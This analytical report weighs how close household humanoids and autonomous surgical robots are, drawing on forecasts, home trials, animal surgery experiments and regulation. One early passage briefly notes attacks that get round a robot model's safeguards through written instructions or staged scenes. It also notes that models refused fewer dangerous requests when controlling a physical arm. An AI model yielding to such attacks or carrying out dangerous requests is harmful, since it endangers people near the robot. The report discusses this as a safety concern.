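Factories make most machines safe in an emergency by cutting their power, but a legged robot would fall, possibly onto a toddler standing next to it. It needs to be able to stop working while keeping its balance, or to sit down before the power is cut. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a separate monitor that detects events such as a person stepping into the robot's workspace and triggers a protective reaction without waiting for the main model to decide. Factories can also keep people away from robots, as BMW did with extra barriers and partitions during its ten-month pilot with Figure's previous robot, but barriers are impractical in a kitchen.

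A wheeled robot avoids most of this risk but can't climb stairs, so on a strict reading it would fail Manifold's requirement to get through multi-level spaces. No home trial has yet shown that a legged robot handles stairs well enough to justify the added risk.

Robots can also cause harm without losing their balance. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't foresee the spill. They also describe attacks that bypass the model's safeguards through a written instruction or a scene arranged in front of its cameras. In the RoboHarm tests, general models refused far fewer dangerous requests when they controlled a real arm than in text, which suggests that the safeguards are weak even without an attack. A company that has tested its robot's language model only in conversation has therefore learned little about what the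 robot will do when a child asks it to do something dangerous.

There is little evidence on injuries in homes because so few humanoids are there. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries rose at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived, but those sites and robots are very different from a home and a NEO. At this scale, even a record with no injuries would be weak evidence of safety. Counterpoint counts fewer than 700 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 for uses such as private homes. If all of them had worked in homes for six months without hurting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 117 robot-years (at 95% confidence), or about 86 injuries a year among 10,000 robots.

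Safety standards do not yet fully cover these robots. The main international standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, was first published in 2014, before robots learned chores from video. In 2025, engineers were still drafting ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that balance actively. A maker that followed both would still have no agreed test for whether a humanoid is safe to leave alone with a two-year-old.

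In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, the year 1X hopes to start selling outside the United States. Perlo and colleagues argue that the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act overlap in ways that create "confusing and tangled requirements". They recommend mandatory testing and certification for such robots and clearer rules on liability. Remote operation makes liability even harder to assign. If NEO drops a pan of hot water during a booked session, the cause might be the operator, the robot's balance controller or the owner who left a toy on the floor.

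### Homes in 2028 and 2030

Børnich said in spring 2026 that humanoids could reach a critical mass in society as early as 2028. If 1X delivers even a tenth of its planned 100,000 robots, thousands of families will have a humanoid by then. Results from homes so far suggest that these robots will do a few simple chores by themselves, need help several times a week and rely on remote operators for most other jobs.

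Manifold's threshold is much further away. Getting from Figure's 44% failure rate to 5% means halving it about three times. The rate would have to halve every nine months to reach 5% by the end of 2028, or every 13 months to reach it by Manifold's deadline of 1 January 2030. Robots have improved that fast on individual jobs. Generalist's robots cut their failures even faster on three tasks, but they had practised each one and didn't have to deal with a new house.

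By 2030, a robot could therefore realistically tidy, fold laundry and make beds reliably in most homes. Manifold's question requires much more, though, and no published trial has measured dishwashing, cooking, plant care or pet care in unseen homes. 1X also won't let NEO cook. The evidence from homes alone supports the roughly 30% that Metaculus' forecasters implied in late 2025 better than the 49% on Manifold.

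Repeating Figure's trial under the same rules would be a good test of this view. The robot would need to succeed about 77% of the time in autumn 2027 to be on course for 2030, or about 83% to be on course for the end of 2028.

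## Forecasts and experiments on autonomous surgery

Elon Musk expects a humanoid robot to outperform the best surgeons several years before Metaculus' forecasters expect a reliable robot to do housework. In an interview published on 6 January 2026 (eWeek, *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans*, 2026), the podcaster Peter Diamandis asked him when Tesla's Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk replied "Three years" and added that he meant "three years at scale" (The Independent, *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*). He thought there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than human surgeons. Three years from the interview is January 2029, although Fortune gives his date as 2030.

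The claim that the robots will outnumber surgeons is implausible even if the robots become skilled. The world has roughly a million specialist surgeons, so Tesla would have to put more than a million surgical robots into hospitals, and it built its first production-quality Optimus only in October 2026.

### Replies to Musk and other forecasts

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". He argued that human bodies vary too much for robots to be programmed accurately, that plastic, burn and trauma surgery border on art, and that comparing the outcomes of robots and surgeons would take years. His first argument is weaker against the newest surgical robots, because they learn from recorded operations instead of following a program. Variation between patients is still a problem for them, but more recordings can reduce it. His argument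 about comparing outcomes applies however good the robots get.

Caplan also said that robot drivers still can't get taxis safely through city streets and that surgery is just as hard. Waymo already carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the comparison is out of date. Waymo's history still supports his view of the pace of progress, since it began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its first driverless service to the public in 2020.

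A doctor in surgical training replied to Musk in Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026). He thinks Musk confuses the fast progress of robots in controlled industrial settings with the much slower progress of technology in hospitals. He points out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that machines would replace radiologists by 2021. The number of radiologists in the UK has instead grown by about 5% a year, and Hinton has admitted that his timeline was wrong. The growth in radiologists is good evidence against Musk's advice that applying to medical school is "pointless", but weaker evidence about how skilled machines will become, because software can get better at a task without replacing the people who do it. Both men have a stake in the question, since Musk sells the robots and the trainee is preparing for the job.

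Other forecasts concern much more modest events than Musk's, or put the date much later.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | Optimus outperforms the best surgeons, in large numbers | About 2029 |
| Manifold, July 2025 | A robot does more than 75% of one operation on a person autonomously | 32% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | First fully autonomous surgery or procedure on a person | Even odds by July 2032 |
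| AI researchers, 2016 | AI outperforms humans at working as a surgeon | By 2053 |

The last date comes from the first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Its respondents expected AI to outperform people in retail work by 2031, 22 years before surgery. They were not surgeons, and their forecasts for physical tasks have proved too early in some cases and too late in others. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents to a later round, in 2023, gave a 10% chance that every human occupation could be automated by 2037. If those respondents were consistent, they gave surgery at least a 10% chance by then.

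In Metaculus' *When will the first fully autonomous surgery or procedure be performed* (2023), 49 forecasters gave a 25% chance of this happening before February 2029 and a 25% chance of it happening after February 2037. Interpolating between February 2029 and the median date gives about a 32% chance by the start of 2030, the same as the Manifold market's probability. The two sites differed by about 20 percentage points on household robots.

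The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the forecasts cover different events and the Manifold market is tiny, with about 1,500 mana behind it. A single operation anywhere in the world would satisfy Manifold's *Will surgical robots perform more than 75% of a surgical procedure*, provided that it has ethical and regulatory oversight and is presented in a journal or at a medical conference. A surgeon may stand by to take over. The rules exclude existing semi-autonomous procedures, such as laser eye surgery and orthopaedic drilling. They also require "a preclinical study", which normally means one done before any tests on people, but the title requires a human patient. If the market's creator followed the title, animal experiments would not count.

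Performing a single autonomous operation is far easier than outperforming the best surgeons everywhere, so forecasters who gave the first only about a one-in-three chance by 2030 must have considered the second very unlikely. Both forecasts predate most of the experiments described below, so today's forecasters might be more optimistic about a first operation.

### Who controls today's surgical robots

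Surgeons steer nearly all of the robots that hospitals use. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Surgeons did about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy the movements inside the patient. This is teleoperation, like 1X's remote service for its NEO robot, but with a highly trained operator in the same room. Surgeons may also get a better sense of touch than NEO's operators. In September 2026 Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its latest model, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

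Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists the usual names of the levels. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar scale, from 1 to 5, to the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

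| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Not on Lee's scale | |
| 1, robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preset action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional or supervised autonomy | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
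| 4, high autonomy | Makes its own plan, carries it out and adjusts it | 0 | |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 | |

Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. Each of the three does one narrow job that a computer can plan in advance from images. Bone suits a robot especially well because it is rigid, so a plan made from a scan still fits during the operation.

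Experts do not agree on how to apply the scale. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine cuts tissue by itself after the surgeon approves the settings. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at level 0. Lee's grading fits the definition of level 4 better. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a level 4 robot interprets new data during the operation and changes its plan, whereas a milling robot carries out a plan that the surgeon has already checked. A robot described as having "level 4 autonomy" may therefore not have chosen what to cut.

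Optimus would have to reach level 5, or at least level 4, to do what Musk describes. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people.

The experiment closest to Musk's idea used humanoids under full human control. In July 2026, surgeons and engineers at the University of California, San Diego, reported in Nature that they had removed gallbladders from live pigs with Unitree G1 humanoids, which surgeons steered remotely. One operation used a humanoid and a human assistant, and another used two humanoids working together. The robots' three-fingered hands held ordinary surgical instruments through adapters.

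The G1 weighs 27 kg and a conventional surgical robot about 800 kg, according to New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*, so a small clinic could find room for a G1. But the operations took longer than usual, the team had to recalibrate the robots partway through, and the delay between the surgeon's movements and the robot's remained a problem. Geo News' *Humanoid robots perform historic live surgery for first time ever* (2026) reported that tethers kept the robots from falling on the animals. These experiments show that a cheap humanoid body can hold and move surgical tools well enough when a surgeon makes all the decisions, but not whether software could replace the surgeon.

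### STAR and SRT-H

The best-known autonomous operation on soft tissue in live animals dates from 2022, when a Johns Hopkins University group used its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew the cut ends of the bowel back together in four pigs. The robot projected a grid of light points onto the tissue, built a three-dimensional model from them and tracked the tissue as it moved. It then offered the operator several stitching plans and carried out the one the operator chose, which puts it at about level 3. Its stitches were more evenly spaced and more consistent in depth than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

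STAR placed 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, and completed 83% without human help, according to Knowable Magazine. At 83%, a join with 20 stitches would need a person to step in three or four times on average, and only about one join in 40 would need no help. STAR also relied on software written for this one task and on markers placed on the tissue, so it could not easily learn another operation.

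Researchers at the same university then tried a learned system. In *SRT-H*, published in Science Robotics in July 2025, the robot did one phase of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs, clipping and then cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body.

The system has two policies. The upper one watches video from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) and gives instructions in plain language, such as "clip the second duct". The lower one turns each instruction into movements of the instruments. If a grasp goes wrong, the upper policy can give a correction, such as moving the left arm slightly to the right. The training data came from surgeons working on 34 gallbladders and consisted of about 17 hours of video with 16,000 motions, according to OODA Loop's *Surgical robots take step towards fully autonomous operations*.

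The robot completed the phase on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before. This result shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 69% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

Despite its perfect score, the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder and needed a person to change its instruments, according to Improve the News' *Robot Performs Surgery Autonomously With 100% Success Rate*. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset covering the same phase of the surgery, divides the work into 17 tasks, so the robot made roughly one correction for every three tasks. A bad grasp that delays the robot by a few seconds on a dead organ could tear the artery on a living one before the robot could correct it.

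*ImitateCholec* contains over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. That is about 30 for each task on each gallbladder, so most of them repeat the same movement on the same organ. A policy has only 34 examples from which to learn how anatomy varies between bodies, just as a household robot's ability to learn how homes vary depends on how many homes are in its training data.

Axel Krieger, who led the work, told the radio programme Science Friday that his group had compared the robot with only one surgeon. The robot was slower, partly because the researchers ran it slowly enough that they could intervene, but its movements were smoother. He described the study as a demonstration of feasibility.

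Some press reports overstated what the robot did by saying it removed the gallbladder. Before clipping the duct and the artery, a surgeon has to free them from the surrounding fat and be sure which is which. Mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct can cause one of the most feared injuries in this operation. The robot in *SRT-H* was given organs on which it did not have to do this work under the conditions found in a patient, with bleeding, breathing and scarred tissue.

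### Live animals in 2026

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on living tissue, in rabbits. Some of them work for Rosota, a surgical robotics company in Seoul, so they have an interest in the result. Because most keyhole surgery is still done by hand, they collected training data by clipping a small sensor unit onto the shaft of a surgeon's ordinary instruments, rather than by steering a robot. The unit measured how the instrument turned, how deep it went into the body and how far its jaws were open.

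The surgeon recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix in four live rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two general-purpose robot arms in four other live rabbits. The procedure had four phases: approaching the appendix with a grasper, lifting it, approaching with the second instrument, and cutting with an electric current that also seals the tissue. The policy completed the procedure in three rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

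Yee and colleagues believe theirs was the first learned policy to fire an electrosurgical instrument in a live animal. The main safety measure was how far the instrument shafts strayed from their entry points. Instruments enter the body through tubes in the abdominal wall, and a shaft that pushes sideways against its tube can tear the wall. Under the policy's control, the shafts never strayed more than 0.84 mm, well inside the 5 mm limit. They exceeded the limit that day only while a person was steering the robot.

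With three successes out of four, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above about 25%. If we exclude the fourth rabbit, on which the policy never acted, this lower bound rises to about 37%.

The policy was also in control only briefly, for 34, 17 and 15 seconds in the three successful rabbit trials. The surgeon placed the instruments and checked their positions before handing over control, and could take it back at any moment. Removing a human appendix usually takes more than half an hour, most of it spent getting access, finding the appendix, freeing it and closing up. Half a minute of work would fall far short of Manifold's requirement that the robot do over 75% of the operation.

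The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate the current phase, because the policy's input is only the last fifth of a second of video, which is too little to identify the phase. A second program, meant to recognise the phase from the video, matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, no better than random guessing among the four phases. *SRT-H*'s upper policy solved the same problem on dead organs, where the view is cleaner. Nobody has yet shown one learned system that both chooses the steps and carries them out in a living body.

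Yee and colleagues also found that training first on dead tissue helped little. They trained one policy on the live rabbits alone and another that had first learned from 533 recordings on rabbit cadavers. The two made almost the same errors when trained with all the live recordings. The cadaver training helped noticeably only when they used a quarter of the live data. If this is true of larger animals, *SRT-H*'s perfect score on excised gallbladders is weak evidence of how the same system would do in a live pig.

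Other groups work on automating the surgical assistant's job. In 2025, a group led by Yonghao Long tested simulation-trained policies on a live animal in three assisting tasks: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. Several 2026 studies used artificial or excised tissue.

- **Camera.** Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, taught a robot to move the endoscope on request, from 235 demonstrations. On an artificial body it succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, 80% of the time at finding or following an instrument's tip, and 50% of the time at levelling the horizon.
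- **Holding the bowel.** In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a surgeon pointed with an instrument, and the robot grasped the bowel there and held it out of the way. It succeeded 80% of the time on excised pig tissue after training only on artificial tissue.
- **Thread.** *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several general-purpose learning methods on following the surgeon's thread during stitching, and judged this kind of help feasible.
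- **Second pair of hands.** In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, the same surgeon worked on an artificial body with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants of three levels of experience. Keeping the surgeon the same makes it easier to attribute any difference to the assistant.

The first surgical robot the FDA cleared, in 1993, was a camera holder. Thirty-three years later, a learned camera system still levels the horizon only half the time on a dummy, although it now responds to requests phrased as in speech, such as to follow a particular instrument. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* considers camera work and holding tissue the natural places to start, because automating them relieves the surgeon of routine work without taking over any judgement. A badly aimed camera also does no harm if the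 surgeon notices and stops.

### Methods that surgical and household robots share

Surgical and household robotics use much of the same technology. Yee's policy combines a general, non-medical image model with a method for generating robot movements developed for everyday manipulation. The idea of collecting data with hand-held tools comes from household robotics, where people record chores with a hand-held gripper. The arms were ordinary Franka laboratory arms, so a surgical robot does not always need purpose-built ones.

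*SRT-H*'s division of labour also appears in household robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which a high-level model interprets the request and hands each subtask to a separate action model. The failure in the live rabbits was in recognising the current step. A general model that became much better at following a long chore on video could plausibly help with this, and that is the most likely way for progress in household robots to reach the operating room.

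General models are much less suited to moving the instruments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 4% of precision tasks in simulation and can take tens of seconds to make a decision, while Yee's policy issued new commands five times a second. Trained general policies have also done badly. Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for medical robots, to their task, but none of the 24 saved versions they tested in a simulator closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue. The bowel-holding study also found that current general models fail to learn high-precision surgical work when data are scarce, and a small specialised policy outperformed them.

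These failures may be due more to a lack of data than to the models, because surgical researchers have far less data than the companies training household robots. Surgery could catch up quickly because da Vinci systems record the surgeon's movements during ordinary operations. If each of the 3.15 million procedures in 2025 yielded one hour of recordings, the total would be about 360 years of data, six times what Generalist had collected by April 2026. Surgery already has the kind of working fleet that Ken Goldberg wants robots to learn from, but researchers lack access to the recordings, which concern patients and would have to come from hospitals or from Intuitive.

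Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in simulation and found that better prediction went with more dangerous behaviour. As they let more of the image model adapt to the task, its prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strayed too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Correcting small timing differences between the sensors made the prediction error slightly worse but raised the success rate for lifting the appendix from 19% to 81%. Most scaling studies in household robotics rely on prediction error, so falling error curves like those in Figure's and NVIDIA's studies may overstate how much safer or more useful the companies' robots have become.

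### Why narrow surgical steps could come first

Robots could take over parts of surgery before any robot reliably runs a household, and to a small extent they already have. Robots with level 3 autonomy mill bone and harvest hair follicles on paying patients.

A surgical robot works in a prepared setting and has advantages that a household robot lacks. The patient lies still under anaesthetic, the endoscope carries its own light, and staff lay out a known set of instruments. An instrument that enters through a tube in the abdominal wall can move in four ways instead of six, which makes its position easier to measure and control.

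The largest advantage surgical robots have over household robots is that a surgeon is standing next to them. A surgical robot that needs help with one stitch in six could still be worth using, because the surgeon is already scrubbed and watching. A household robot that needs help three times per chore is useless, since its owner bought it to free up time for other things.

Musk justified his forecast by the shortage of good surgeons, but a surgeon on standby for a robot can't treat anyone else. The robot may still shorten the operation or free an assistant who would otherwise hold the camera. To relieve the shortage, one surgeon would have to supervise several operations at once, and help would then no longer be immediate.

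Regulation may also favour small steps. The FDA treats all surgical robots as medium-risk devices. It cleared 44 of the 49 in Lee's review through a route that requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 19 of the 49 came with data from clinical tests. A maker could add a little autonomy to each new version and compare it each time with the one before. Lee and colleagues call this pattern predicate creep and warn that it can let complex devices onto the market without clinical evidence that they are safe. Even so, this step-by-step route would make a robot that places clips on command likely to arrive much sooner than one that operates alone.

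### Why a good household robot would prove little about surgery

Manifold's household standard allows a robot to fail at most 5% of chores. If a robot failed 5% of the time on each of the 17 tasks in *SRT-H*, which cover only one phase of a gallbladder removal, it would complete all 17 without a failure 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷).

Failures would also matter far more in surgery than in housework. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists irreversible consequences among the constraints that separate robots from software, and most surgical actions have them. A robot that cuts an artery by mistake may have a few seconds to stop the bleeding, while blood covers its camera.

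Living tissue is also harder for a robot to handle than laundry, which is soft and varied too but doesn't move on its own. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 article on autonomous surgery, compares the anatomy to a road and the instruments to a car, and attributes most of the difficulty to the anatomy. Patients differ inside, organs move with each breath and with the bowel's own contractions, and different organs can look and feel alike. Operating in the chest is harder still, because the heart and the large blood vessels lie close to the lungs.

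Experience in homes would not teach a robot about these things, because it would involve varied furniture and fabric but no blood vessels. Yee's finding that practice on dead rabbits barely helped with live ones suggests that even closely related experience may not transfer. Household success would be better evidence about durability, balance and the quality of hands, which matter if the surgical robot is to be a humanoid like Optimus. The trainee in Future Medicine doubts that it will be, and expects autonomous surgery to come from purpose-built, tightly constrained machines. ARPA-H, the American agency that funds ambitious health research, has made a similar choice. Its programme, reported by BioWorld in November 2025, aims to develop tiny robots that would do part or all of some procedures by themselves.

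Surgical robots face years of regulatory approval that household robots don't. 1X can sell NEO before it works on its own. Lee and colleagues write that the FDA might require its strictest form of approval, which takes much more time and money, for surgical robots at levels 4 and 5. They add that a robot making its own decisions might count as practising medicine, which medical societies oversee more than the FDA does. Liability would also have to change. With today's more autonomous robots, responsibility falls on the surgeon, who reviews the plan and decides whether to go ahead. If no surgeon decides, the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else would be liable for an injury, and no regulator has settled who.

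Surgeons may be a smaller obstacle. In an international survey the trainee cites, 97% were willing to use AI in their clinical work, though 53% had significant ethical concerns.

To illustrate Caplan's point about comparing outcomes, suppose good surgeons cause a serious complication in 1% of cases of a certain operation, and a robot halves that to 0.5%. A randomised trial with the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) would need about 4,700 patients in each group. Twenty hospitals that each enrolled 200 patients a year would take more than two years to recruit them, for one type of operation. Musk's forecast covers all of surgery and ends in January 2029, and the trials would have to begin with a robot that nobody has yet allowed to operate on a person, so his claim is almost certainly wrong as he stated it.

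The 32% forecast for a single operation before 2030 is much easier to defend, because the robot doesn't have to be compared with surgeons and the operation can happen in whichever country approves it first. The forecast still looks somewhat high. Learned policies have controlled instruments in live animals for seconds at a time, but the forecast requires a robot to perform more than three-quarters of an operation on a person, with enough time left to publish the result. An operation on a live pig from the first cut to the last stitch, with the software choosing each step, would be a good reason to raise the estimate.
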